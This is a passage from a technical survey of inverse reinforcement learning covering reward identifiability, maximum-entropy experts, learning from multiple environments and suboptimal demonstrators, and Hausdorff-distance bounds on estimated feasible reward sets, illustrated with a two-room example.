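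The choice of loss has a similar effect. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that the size of a constant margin is arbitrary, because the weights can grow with it. But the relative margins for different policies matter. In the corridor, requiring a margin of 1 over each of the other three policies gives weights proportional to (−1, −4, 5). If the margin is instead the number of "left" moves in the table, the weights are proportional to (−4, −1, 5). The expert and the features are the same in both cases, but room 2 is the worst under the first reward and room 1 is the worst under the second.

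### Whether good imitation is enough

This arbitrariness may not matter for an apprentice. If the task is to drive as well as the teacher on the same kind of road, a policy that does so under every plausible reward is a complete solution. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to language models that learn from examples of good answers. A model needs to produce only one correct solution to a mathematics problem, even if there are millions.

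Their learner starts with a finite list of candidate rewards, each of which marks every answer as right or wrong, and gives them equal weight. For each question, it chooses the answer with the most weighted support, and the expert then gives a correct answer. The learner discards every candidate that marks the expert's answer wrong, and doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that marks the learner's answer wrong. The total weight never increases, but the true reward's weight doubles with every mistake, so a learner with N candidates makes at most log₂ N mistakes. With a million candidates, it makes at most 19 mistakes. The expert's answers don't reveal which of the learner's answers were wrong, and many candidates may remain at the end.

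The same defence raises the question of whether an apprentice needs a reward at all. Syed and Schapire (2010), in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, proved that if a classifier predicts the expert's actions with error rate ε, the resulting loss in value is at most of order √ε, or of order ε if the expert is close to optimal. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) presents a method that matches expected features without optimising an explicit reward.

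In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano describes Abbeel and Ng's reward as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner's attempts. This causes trouble when the learner cannot fully match the expert. In Christiano's example, a human player sometimes collects a star in a video game, which the learner cannot do. Collecting stars then becomes the best sign of a human player, so the learner may pursue stars and score few points, even if it could have matched the human's score.

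The defence does not help anyone who wants the reward itself, whether to explain behaviour or to use it under different dynamics. The margin methods produced three different rewards for the corridor. In all three, room 3 is at least as good as any other room, but the rewards differ on rooms 1 and 2 because of how a planner broke ties and which loss a designer chose.

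## Assumptions and extra data that shrink the set

Constant rewards, including zero, stay feasible no matter how many environments a learner observes or how many exactly optimal experts it watches, as Amin and Singh argued. To rule them out, the learner has to add an assumption. It can require a gap between the expert and the alternatives, as the margin methods do, or assume something about how experts make mistakes.

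### Mistakes that depend on their cost

Real experts sometimes choose badly, and they plausibly make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. Ziebart and colleagues built this idea into IRL in 2008 with a method called maximum entropy IRL. In the version that theorists usually analyse, the agent receives a bonus for acting unpredictably. At each step it gets its reward plus λ times the entropy of its policy in the current state, −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The best policy for this combined objective is

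π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ),

where Q now includes future entropy bonuses. The constant λ is the temperature. For each λ of value that an action loses, the agent becomes about 2.7 times less likely to take it. As λ shrinks towards zero, the agent approaches an ordinary optimal one.

With a reward of zero, all actions have the same Q-value, so the agent chooses uniformly at random. The zero reward, like every other degenerate reward, therefore fits only an expert that acts uniformly at random.

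Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains. The agent's optimal value is V(s) = λ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ), so taking logarithms of the policy gives λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting the Bellman equation for Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

We can choose the numbers V(s) freely. If we then compute r from the formula, exp((r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′))/λ) equals π(a | s) exp(V(s)/λ). Summing over actions gives exp(V(s)/λ), because the probabilities add up to 1, so V is the value function for this reward and π is its optimal policy. Cao and colleagues also point out that a reward has |S||A| entries and a policy fixes |S|(|A| − 1) of them, which leaves one free number per state.

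The formula has the same form as the one for an exactly optimal expert, with λ log π(a | s) in place of the penalty term −ζ(s, a). λ times the difference between two actions' log-probabilities is the difference between their Q-values, so the learner can now measure the penalties it could previously choose freely, and only the shaping part is still unknown.

Suppose λ is 0.25 and the expert picks the action that leads to R with probability 0.88 in each of the two rooms. The table shows two rewards that predict exactly this behaviour.

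| Room | Action | Probability | Reward if V = 0 everywhere | Reward if V(L) = 1.06 and V(R) = 2.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | move | 0.88 | −0.03 | 0 |
| L | stay | 0.12 | −0.53 | 0 |
| R | stay | 0.88 | −0.03 | 1 |
| R | move | 0.12 | −0.53 | 1 |

The first reward, λ log π, rewards imitating the expert and still fails when "move" and "stay" swap effects. The second is the familiar 1 for being in R. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum entropy methods implicitly favour rewards like the first. These methods make the probability of a trajectory depend on the exponential of its total reward, which amounts to assuming a constant V and λ = 1. The expert in such a model chooses each action only for its immediate reward.

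One noisy expert can be enough if the reward depends only on the state. In the two rooms, λ times the log-odds of heading for R must then equal 0.5(V(R) − V(L)). Odds of 0.88 to 0.12 give V(R) − V(L) = 1, and the difference in reward between the rooms is also 1. An exactly optimal expert revealed only that R was at least as good as L. The assumption can be tested because it requires the odds to be the same in both rooms. If the expert headed for R 88% of the time from L but stayed in R only 60% of the time, no reward that depends only on the room would fit.

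This does not work in every environment. Suppose an agent alternates between daytime and night-time states whatever it does. Adding 1 to the reward of every daytime state and subtracting 1/γ from the reward of every night-time state does not change how policies rank, so the learner cannot determine how daytime rewards compare with night-time rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that, if transitions are deterministic, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the states do not split up in this way.

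The main weakness of this approach is that the noise model may be wrong. An expert that takes the wrong action 12% of the time through inattention, however large the penalty, would produce the same data in the two rooms. Its mistakes would not reveal the size of the penalties, and the estimated gap of 0.5 would be meaningless. A wrong temperature is less harmful. Assuming λ = 0.5 instead of 0.25 would double every gap, so the learner would recover twice the reward, apart from shaping. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept that people do not follow the entropy model. They extend their results to any strongly convex function in place of the entropy term, but the learner still has to know which function describes the expert.

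### Designing the tasks

A learner that can change the environment can find out more about the reward, even from an exactly optimal expert. Amin and Singh give an algorithm for the case where the learner can choose any transition probabilities and the reward depends only on the state.

The algorithm first finds the best state with a knockout tournament. The learner pairs up the states and lets the expert either stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. Each experiment halves the candidates for the best state, and a similar tournament finds the worst. For every other state, the learner then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. The learner adjusts the odds until the expert is nearly indifferent, which locates the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. It can do this for all states at once, so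 it needs only on the order of log(d/ε) experiments for d states and accuracy ε. This recovers the reward up to a shift and a change of scale, provided the true reward is not constant.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) assume the expert maximises the sum of their own unknown reward and a known reward specific to each task. In the paper's driving example, the known reward is for parallel parking, and the unknown reward covers the principles of good driving, such as not boxing in other cars.

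A known task reward gives the learner a unit for measuring the expert's intrinsic reward and a way to test whether that reward is zero. Suppose someone pays the expert 0.5 for each step in L. An expert with no preferences would go to L for the money, while one with an intrinsic reward of 1 for being in R would still go to R. Seeing the expert go to R therefore rules out an intrinsic reward of zero. This is consistent with Amin and Singh's argument because the expert's total reward is now partly known.

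If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find the reward by binary search. In each state, the expert either stays forever or leaves for a reference state whose reward is fixed at zero. It stays if the sum of the unknown reward and the task reward is positive and leaves if it is negative, so each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards in every state. For rewards between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations give an accuracy of about 0.001, regardless of the number of states. The reward is unique up to a constant, which is set by fixing the reference state's reward at zero.

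In practice, the agent rarely chooses its tasks, so Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in any order, including one chosen by an adversary. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the human demonstrates a better one only if the proposal is more than ε worse than optimal. The agent keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true reward and acts as if the centre were correct. After a mistake, it knows that the human's policy is better under the true reward, although its own policy was at least as good under the centre. The true reward must therefore lie on one side of a plane through the centre. The agent discards the other side and encloses what remains in a smaller ellipsoid.

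Rewards very close to the true one never leave the ellipsoid, so the shrinking has to stop. This limits the number of mistakes to 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε), or about 1,600 for d = 10 unknown rewards and ε = 0.01. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method makes on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. Neither result guarantees that the agent finds the reward. If the agent gets the same task every day, it can keep copying the first demonstration and learn nothing more. The method also relies on the human to recognise when a proposed policy is poor.

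### Two environments

With noisy experts, two environments can be enough, and the learner need not design either of them. Suppose two experts have the same reward but act under different dynamics or discount factors. Each expert's policy gives its own formula for the reward, with its own unknown value function, and the two formulas have to agree. For every action a, this means that

(I − γ₁P_a¹)V₁ − (I − γ₂P_a²)V₂ = λ(log π₂(a | ·) − log π₁(a | ·)),

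where the superscripts and subscripts 1 and 2 mark the two environments. These are |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward changes both value functions by constants and neither policy. The matrix on the left therefore has rank at most 2|S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank reaches this maximum. Cao and colleagues had already stated an equivalent condition in terms of pairs of value functions, but it is harder to check.

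The two rooms and their swapped version pass the test because the rank is 3, as required for two states. Suppose a degenerate reward for the original rooms, built from V₁, is also degenerate after the swap. Solving the equations then gives V₁(L) = V₁(R), so the reward is constant. Demonstrations in both versions therefore determine the expert's reward up to a constant.

Observing the expert at two discount factors is also enough to identify the reward in the two rooms. An expert with a reward of 1 for being in R and λ = 0.25 heads for R 88% of the time when γ is 0.5 and 97% of the time when γ is 0.9, because later rewards matter more to it. Under the imitation reward of −0.03 and −0.53, the expert would head for R 88% of the time at either discount factor. In general, two discount factors in the same environment identify the reward if and only if the stacked matrices P_a − P_b for all pairs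 of actions have rank |S| − 1.

Rolland and colleagues found that random environments easily satisfy the rank condition. With 18 states and 5 actions, all 100 random pairs of environments reached the required rank of 35. However, some structured environments fail the condition with any number of experts. If part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of the agent's actions and of everything else, a bonus for rainy days adds the same amount to every policy's return, so nobody can infer from any expert's behaviour whether the bonus exists.

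This ambiguity is harmless as long as the weather remains outside the agent's control. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for the weaker aim of behaving optimally in a particular new environment. It tests whether every reward that fits the observed experts also gives an optimal policy there. They tested it on a grid with 400 states in which a random wind pushes the agent. Observing four experts, each under a different wind distribution, was not enough to identify the reward, but it was enough for optimal behaviour under other wind distributions.

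Their other example is a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes at random. The model has 400 states, and two experts gave a rank of 552, below the required 799. The rewards consistent with both experts still produced an optimal policy in a third version with different productivity shocks. When Rolland and colleagues also told the learner that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, two experts identified the weights exactly.

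### Environments that are too similar

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the condition can be misleading when the learner has only recordings of the experts' behaviour. Their example has two states and two experts, who both get a reward of 1 in the same state. In the first expert's environment, actions do not affect the next state. In the second's, one action in one state has a very small effect, and the rank condition holds however small that effect is. Both experts act almost at random, so they are close to optimal even under the reverse of their true reward. In a third environment where actions matter, an agent that maximises the reversed reward tends to leave the state that the experts were rewarded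 for.

The paper replaces the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. For each environment, the degenerate rewards form a subspace, and the two subspaces share the constant rewards. The second principal angle is the smallest angle between two directions, one from each subspace, that are perpendicular to the constants. If it is zero, the subspaces share another direction and the rank condition fails.

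In the two-room example, the second principal angle between the original rooms and the swapped rooms is 53 degrees. If the second environment swapped the actions only 10% of the time, the angle would be about 5 degrees. The rank condition would still hold, but a small error in an estimated policy would cause a much larger error in the reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make this precise. Suppose both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, and θ is the second principal angle. An agent that uses this reward under any other dynamics then loses at most

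ε̂ / (C sin²(θ/2)),

where C depends on the noise model and the size of the problem. Reducing the angle from 53 to 5 degrees multiplies 1/sin²(θ/2) by more than 100. A companion theorem for a single expert guarantees transfer only to dynamics that are close to the expert's own.

The angle is useful for comparing environments, but the guarantee is too weak for practical use. For entropy-regularised experts, 1/C includes an exponential factor that equals e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, when γ is 0.9 and both the largest reward and the temperature are 1. The theorem covers the worst case, and the researchers do not know how far they could improve its constants. In their tests, two experts crossed a grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger winds increased the angle, and the recovered reward then transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to one with rearranged actions.

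### Choosing where to watch the expert

Changing the environment is often easier than collecting demonstrations. A robotics laboratory can easily alter the weight of an object, but it needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. Villin and colleagues therefore study a learner that has a fixed list of possible dynamics and chooses which to show the expert next. The expert is entropy-regularised with a known temperature, and its reward is a weighted sum of known features. The aim is to find a reward that works well under all the dynamics on the list.

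The method measures how much a demonstration under given dynamics would reveal about the reward weights. Demonstrations contain a lot of information about a small change to the weights if that change would greatly alter the expert's policy. They contain none if the policy would stay the same, which happens when the change is potential shaping under those dynamics or affects only states the agent cannot reach. This information is the curvature of the expert's optimal value as a function of the weights.

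The learner works in two phases:

1. In the warm-up, it takes the dynamics in turn until its estimate of the reward is reliable enough to guide its choices.
2. In the active phase, it picks the dynamics that offer the most information in directions where it has little so far. It then watches the expert, updates its estimate and chooses again.

This rule targets the right quantity because the loss under any dynamics on the list is at most the information still to be gained there, times a factor shared by all of them. The current reward might therefore perform worst under the dynamics with the most information left to gain.

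Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds with m demonstrations each, the loss on every listed environment is at most of order d⋆d_U/(nm), ignoring logarithms. Here d_U is the number of independent directions of the reward that the list can reveal, and d⋆ is a related measure that allows for noise in the demonstrations. The bound requires the warm-up to take at most half the rounds and m not to be too large. For a fixed m, the bound shrinks as 1/n regardless of the length of the list, which affects only the warm-up. For a learner that keeps taking the dynamics in turn, the same analysis gives a bound that grows with the length of the list.

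For dynamics that are not on the list, the bound has a second term that further demonstrations cannot reduce. This term covers aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but that no listed environment reveals. Choosing well from the list does not help with these, so the list itself has to include sufficiently varied environments.

The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a test with 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares and three possible goals. A learner that used the active rule from the start reached the same worst-case loss with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn reached with 100, hence the paper's figure of up to five times fewer demonstrations. However, the faster learner skipped the warm-up, and the researchers bound the time needed to reach a reliable estimate only for a learner that includes it. That version caught up with the faster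 one after about 60 demonstrations.

The active learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In such a maze, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward. This inference depends entirely on the noise model, because an exactly optimal expert could do anything there, and the same demonstration would reveal nothing.

Choosing environments carefully matters only when they differ in what they reveal. In tests on lists of ten random environments, selection made no difference when all ten were equivalent, and when they were all about equally different, the active learner chose them almost in turn. On lists with uneven differences, the worst loss over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations was 0.126 for the active learner without a warm-up and 0.136 with one, compared with 0.196 for taking the environments in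 turn and 0.200 for behavioural cloning. All the tests used small environments, and the method has to solve a planning problem for each set of dynamics, which would take a lot of computation with a long list.

Every approach that uses several environments also assumes that the expert's reward stays the same when the dynamics change. A driver who becomes more cautious on ice may have the same reward but face different risks, or may care about different things in winter. If the reward did change, the learner will wrongly attribute the whole change in behaviour to the dynamics.

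### Adding less skilled experts

A learner can also observe experts of different skill in the same environment. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) give the example of a racing team with professionals, test drivers and young talents. They assume that one expert is exactly optimal and that the learner knows, for each of the others, an upper limit ξ on how much worse it does than the optimal expert from any starting state.

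The formula for the feasible set stays the same, with values V and penalties ζ, but each additional expert limits the penalties. A less skilled expert's loss is at most ξ and equals the discounted sum of the penalties it incurs, so this sum is also at most ξ. These limits are linear in the penalties, which makes them easy to check.

Suppose a novice in the two rooms always stays where it is. Starting from L, it incurs the penalty for staying there at every step, for a total of 2ζ(L, stay). If the learner knows that the novice loses at most 1, then ζ(L, stay) is at most 0.5. The reward of 1 for being in R satisfies this bound because its penalty is exactly 0.5, but the imitation reward violates it with a penalty of 1. The novice never leaves R, so its behaviour doesn't limit the penalty for leaving R.

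An additional expert is most informative if it behaves very differently from the optimal one but performs almost as well. An expert that behaves identically to the optimal one adds no information, and neither does a limit on how much worse an expert may perform if every reward in the permitted range satisfies it. Poiani and colleagues also prove that estimating the smaller set takes at least as much data as estimating the original one, and more if the additional experts rarely take some of their actions.

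Limits of this kind rule out large penalties but not small ones. The imitation reward fails the test at full size but passes when halved, and a degenerate reward always passes because all its penalties are zero. The method therefore helps limit the size of the penalties, which an exactly optimal expert's behavior does not determine, but it cannot remove degenerate rewards from the feasible set.

### Learning without an optimal expert

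Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert altogether. For each demonstrator k, they assume only an upper limit ε_k on how far its return falls short of the best possible. A reward r is feasible if

Σ_{s,a} r(s, a)(d(s, a) − d_k(s, a)) ≤ ε_k for every occupancy measure d and every demonstrator k,

where d_k is the demonstrator's own occupancy measure. With a single demonstrator and a limit of zero, this is the normal cone. A positive limit widens the set, and each further demonstrator adds another constraint, so the set of rewards that satisfy all of them can only shrink. Linear programming can still search it.

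A new demonstrator always shrinks the set if it spends enough time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under a reward that is the same on all N pairs visited so far and zero elsewhere. Each of those pairs has a reward of 1/N, because Kim and colleagues require rewards to add up to 1. A new demonstrator that spends a fraction α of its discounted time on other pairs therefore loses α/N. If that is more than the loss it is allowed, the reward is no longer feasible.

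Kim and colleagues prove two results about how well the set identifies the behaviour of an unobserved ideal expert, both assuming that the stated limits are correct. The simpler result is that if the limits are small and some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the ideal expert, the ideal expert is nearly optimal under every reward in the set.

The other result requires each misleading reward to be ruled out by at least one demonstrator, even if no demonstrator is good. That demonstrator's shortfall must be almost exactly at its limit under a correct reward, and switching to the misleading reward must push the shortfall past that limit. People who are each competent at a different part of a task can together provide this evidence.

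The first experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that carry the agent elsewhere. Demonstrators who did not know about a portal planned as if it did not exist. Each provided 100 recordings of 40 steps, and the researchers set every limit to 0.1. The table compares the new method with a maximum entropy method by the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

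| What the demonstrators know | Number of demonstrators | Kim and colleagues | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator k knows k portals | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Demonstrator k knows k portals | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Each knows one different portal | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

In the last two rows, no demonstrator becomes good, but together they cover all the portals. The new method combines what they know. The maximum entropy method hardly improves, because it treats frequent behaviour as evidence of high reward and most demonstrators ignore most portals. Its noise model is also wrong here, since the demonstrators' mistakes come from ignorance and do not become rarer when they lose more reward.

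The second experiment applied the idea to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, which had to solve arithmetic problems by calling one to five tools in sequence, such as addition and division. Each of five demonstrators knew how to use one tool and made an incorrect call whenever a problem needed another. The researchers measured how often the trained model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong call, where a constant reward would score 0.5. The new method rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five, and averaged 0.702. The maximum entropy method averaged 0.323, worse than chance, because it learned to prefer the incorrect calls that most demonstrators made. The demonstrators were artificial and their gaps in knowledge were complementary, so the experiment shows that the method can work with a neural network but doesn't test it on real human error.

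Constant rewards are still feasible here because every demonstrator is optimal under them, so Kim and colleagues need a selection rule. They choose the reward that maximizes the gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a poor baseline policy. In the language-model experiment, the original model can serve as the baseline. Like Ng and Russell's linear program, this method maximizes a margin, but it lets each demonstrator fall short of optimal by up to its own limit instead of requiring exact optimality.

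The hardest requirement is the limit on each demonstrator's loss, because someone has to state it in units of the reward that the learner is trying to find. In the two-room example, if rewards depend only on the room, telling the learner that the novice loses at most 1 means that R is worth at most 1 more than L. This only sets an upper limit on the scale. The limits become informative when the learner has a fixed range for the reward or can compare several demonstrators. A limit that is too small excludes the true reward, and one that is too large excludes very little. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on a validation set. That requires an independent way to recognise good behaviour, which may be hard to find when nobody has demonstrated it.

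## Measuring how well a set of rewards has been estimated

A learner with limited data does not know the dynamics or the expert's policy exactly. It can estimate both from samples and compute the feasible set of the estimated problem, but that set will usually differ from the true one. We need a definition of distance between sets to judge how serious the difference is.

### Closeness in both directions

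Take the two rooms again, with rewards that depend only on the room and lie between −1 and 1. The permitted rewards form a square, and the feasible ones form the triangle in which R's reward is at least as high as L's. A learner that returns the whole square misses no feasible reward, but it could give the same answer for any expert. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues use an estimate of this kind to show that requiring every feasible reward to have a close match in the estimate is insufficient. Every reward in the estimate must also be close to a feasible one. This second condition is also insufficient by itself, because a learner that always returned only the constant rewards would meet it perfectly.

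The Hausdorff distance combines the two conditions. Write ℛ for the true set, ℛ̂ for the estimate and d(r, r̂) for the largest difference between two rewards in any entry. Then

H(ℛ, ℛ̂) = max{ sup_{r∈ℛ} inf_{r̂∈ℛ̂} d(r, r̂), sup_{r̂∈ℛ̂} inf_{r∈ℛ} d(r, r̂) }.

In words, the distance between two sets is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. For the learner that returns the square, the furthest reward is 1 in L and −1 in R. The nearest feasible reward is zero in both rooms, so the distance is 1. For the learner that returns only constants, the furthest reward is the feasible reward of −1 in L and 1 in R, which is also 1 away from the nearest constant. No two feasible sets can be further apart than this, because both contain the zero reward and every permitted reward is within 1 of zero.

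Feasible sets include their own boundaries, so, as Lazzati and colleagues note, the distance is zero only if the two sets are identical. This choice of d requires the limit on the size of rewards. Without it, two different cones would be infinitely far apart, because multiplying a reward that is in only one cone by 1,000 also multiplies its distance from the other cone by 1,000.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli use the Hausdorff distance to define success. An algorithm meets the (ε, δ) requirement if, for every IRL problem,

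Pr( H(ℛ, ℛ̂) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability allows for unlucky samples. For example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the two sets must be within 0.1 of each other in at least 95% of runs.

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues used a weaker requirement in 2021. They took one target reward from each set and required a close match to each in the other set. The Hausdorff distance is small only if all rewards in both sets have close matches at once, including whichever reward the sampling errors affect most.

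### Rewards, values and policies

Someone who plans with an estimated reward may care less about its entries than about the resulting behaviour. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli therefore compare d with two other distances. The first is the largest difference between the optimal Q-values under r and r̂. The second is the value, measured under r, that an agent loses by following a policy that is optimal for r̂. If several policies are optimal for r̂, this distance is the loss from the worst of them.

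If two rewards differ by at most ε in every entry, their optimal Q-values differ by at most Hε over a horizon of H steps. The loss from using the wrong reward is at most 2Hε, because the agent can overrate its own policy by Hε and underrate the best one by Hε. With a discount factor γ, the limits are ε/(1 − γ) and 2ε/(1 − γ). An algorithm that estimates the set of rewards accurately is also accurate when measured by Q-values or loss, although the error can grow by these factors.

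Rewards with opposite optimal policies can still cause only a small loss when one is used in place of the other. In the two rooms, suppose L is worth 0 and R is worth 0.01 under one reward and −0.01 under another. An agent that uses the second reward chooses the wrong room but loses only 0.01 under the first. If R is instead worth 1 under one reward and 0.1 under the other, the rewards are 0.9 apart but have the same optimal policy, so using either one causes no loss. The distance between rewards is therefore the strictest of the three measures.

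The distance based on loss also depends on which reward is the estimate. If the true reward is 1 in R and the estimate is zero, every policy is optimal for the estimate, and the worst of them loses 1. But if the true reward is zero, no estimate can cause a loss. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues point out that using the worst of the policies that are optimal for the estimate helps discard constant rewards and other degenerate ones.

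Even a perfect estimate of the feasible set contains the imitation reward, so none of these distances removes the original ambiguity. To guarantee good behaviour in a new environment, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues have to assume that every reward feasible in the old environment is also feasible in the new one. This assumption fails for the two rooms when the actions swap effects.

### Two sources of error

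The 2021 work also contains an error-propagation theorem, which traces mistakes about the expert and the dynamics through to the rewards. It uses the explicit form of a feasible reward, with values V and penalties ζ. For every feasible reward r, the estimated set contains a reward r̂ such that, for every state and action,

|r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ ζ(s, a) · m(s, a) + γ |Σ_s′ (p(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)) V(s′)|.

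Here p̂ is the estimated dynamics, and m(s, a) is 1 if the estimated expert policy takes a in s but the true one does not, and 0 otherwise.

The proof constructs r̂ by keeping the same values and penalties but using the estimated dynamics in the shaping part. It also removes the penalty from every action that the learner believes the expert takes, since those actions cannot have a penalty. The resulting reward has the explicit form for the estimated problem, so it belongs to the estimated set. Each of the two terms in the bound measures one of these changes.

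Suppose "stay" in L actually slips into R 10% of the time, but the learner estimates 20%. For the reward of 1 in R, the values are still 1 in L and 2 in R, because the expert never stays in L. The error in the dynamics is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.05, and the constructed reward for staying in L is −0.05 instead of 0. The bound is loose here because the original reward is still feasible under the estimated dynamics, so its true distance from the estimated set is zero.

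A mistake about the expert's actions can cause a much larger error. If the learner infers that the expert sometimes stays in L, it must remove that penalty, which is 0.45 for the reward in R and 1 for the imitation reward.

The same bound holds with the roles reversed when we start from a reward in the estimated set and look for a match in the true set. The harmful mistake is now missing an action that the expert takes, because the estimate may then penalise an action that must have no penalty. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues observe that removing the policy error in this direction requires finding all of the expert's actions in each state, while finding one per state is enough in the other direction. These tasks are the same for a deterministic expert, who takes only one action in each state.

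The bound does not depend on how often the expert takes an action, because any action that an optimal expert ever takes has zero penalty. As a result, two almost identical policies can have feasible sets that are as far apart as possible. Suppose one expert always moves when in L, and another stays there once in a thousand visits. For the first expert, a reward of 1 for each of its actions and −1 for the others is feasible. For the second, moving and staying in L must be equally good, and every reward that satisfies this is at least 1 away from the first expert's reward.

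If the expert takes an action 1% of the time, a learner has a 37% chance of not seeing it in 100 queries. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli therefore assume a known minimum probability for every action the expert ever takes. They prove that without such a minimum, the number of samples needed has no upper limit.

### When the set changes smoothly

The reward r̂ from the error-propagation theorem can exceed the size limit. If r is already 1 somewhere, a correction of 0.05 may raise it to 1.05, outside the bounded set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli fix this by dividing the whole reward by 1 + e, where e is the largest correction. The rescaled reward is still feasible and differs from r by at most 2e/(1 + e), compared with at most e before rescaling.

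This leads to their continuity theorem,

H(ℛ, ℛ̂) ≤ 2ρ/(1 + ρ),

where ρ measures how different the true and estimated problems are:

ρ = max over s, a and h of (H − h + 1) × ( u_h(s, a) + Σ_s′ |p_h(s′ | s, a) − p̂_h(s′ | s, a)| ).

The term u_h(s, a) is 1 if the expert takes the action in one problem and never takes it in the other, and 0 otherwise. The factor H − h + 1 is the number of steps left, and it appears because a mistake about the next state can affect everything that follows. The bound is at most 2ρ, so small errors in the dynamics can move the set only slightly. This property is called Lipschitz continuity.

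Suppose the horizon is ten steps and the learner has estimated the expert's actions correctly. Its only mistake is at the first step, where there are two possible next states and its estimate of the probability of one is off by 0.001. The other probability is off by the same amount in the opposite direction, so ρ = 10 × 0.002 = 0.02 and the feasible sets are at most 0.039 apart. If the error were 0.05, ρ and the bound would both be 1, and the bound would be uninformative because feasible sets are never more than 1 apart.

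A single mistake about which actions the expert takes also makes ρ at least 1, so the theorem is informative only once the learner has identified the expert's actions in every state and at every step. After that, only the dynamics matter. The theorem therefore still holds despite the understated limit on penalties mentioned earlier, which affects only the policy term.

### Rewards on states alone

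The continuity theorem allows the reward to depend on the state, the action and the step. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli give three examples in which the theorem fails under a common restriction on the reward.

The first restricts rewards to states. The agent starts in state s₀ and has two steps. At the first step, action a₂ leads to s₊ or s₋ with probability 1/2 each. Action a₁, which the expert chooses, leads to s₊ with probability 1/2 + ε/4 and to s₋ with probability 1/2 − ε/4. The learner's estimate swaps these last two probabilities, so each is off by ε/2 and the total error is ε.

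Both actions earn the same reward in s₀, so only the second step matters. Under the true dynamics, the expert is optimal if

(1/2 + ε/4) r(s₊) + (1/2 − ε/4) r(s₋) ≥ (1/2) r(s₊) + (1/2) r(s₋).

Subtracting the right-hand side leaves (ε/4)(r(s₊) − r(s₋)) ≥ 0, so the condition is r(s₊) ≥ r(s₋), however small ε is. Under the estimated dynamics, the same steps give r̂(s₊) ≤ r̂(s₋). The true and estimated sets are opposite halves of a square that meet only along its diagonal.

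Now take the feasible reward r(s₊) = 1 and r(s₋) = −1. To reach the estimated set, we have to lower r(s₊), raise r(s₋), or do both until they are equal, which takes a total change of at least 2. At least one value must therefore change by at least 1, and setting both to zero changes each by exactly 1. The Hausdorff distance is 1 for every positive ε.

With ε = 0.004, the true probability is 0.501 and the estimate is 0.499. A learner that sampled a₁ a thousand times would get an estimate below 1/2 about 46% of the time. Using the samples differently would not solve the problem, because no single estimate can be less than 1/2 away from both sets. Any method with an error below 1/2 must determine which side of 1/2 the probability is on, and no fixed number of samples is enough for every ε.

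If rewards may depend on actions, the same error does almost no harm. With the reward above, a₁ is worse than a₂ by 0.002 under the estimated dynamics. Adding 0.001 to the immediate reward for a₁ and subtracting 0.001 from that for a₂ makes them tie, so the estimated set contains a reward within 0.001 of the original. This correction is impossible if rewards depend only on states.

### Rewards that do not vary with time

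In the second example, rewards may depend on actions but must be the same at both steps. The agent starts in s₀, where it can "wait" or "work", and may fall into s₁, which it cannot leave. The expert waits at the first step and works at the second. The agent stays in s₀ with probability 1/2 if it works and 1/2 + ε/4 if it waits. The learner estimates the latter probability as 1/2 − ε/4.

Write w and k for the rewards for waiting and working in s₀, and z for the reward in s₁. The expert works at the last step, so k ≥ w. For waiting to be optimal at the first step under the estimated dynamics, we need

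w − k ≥ (ε/4)(k − z).

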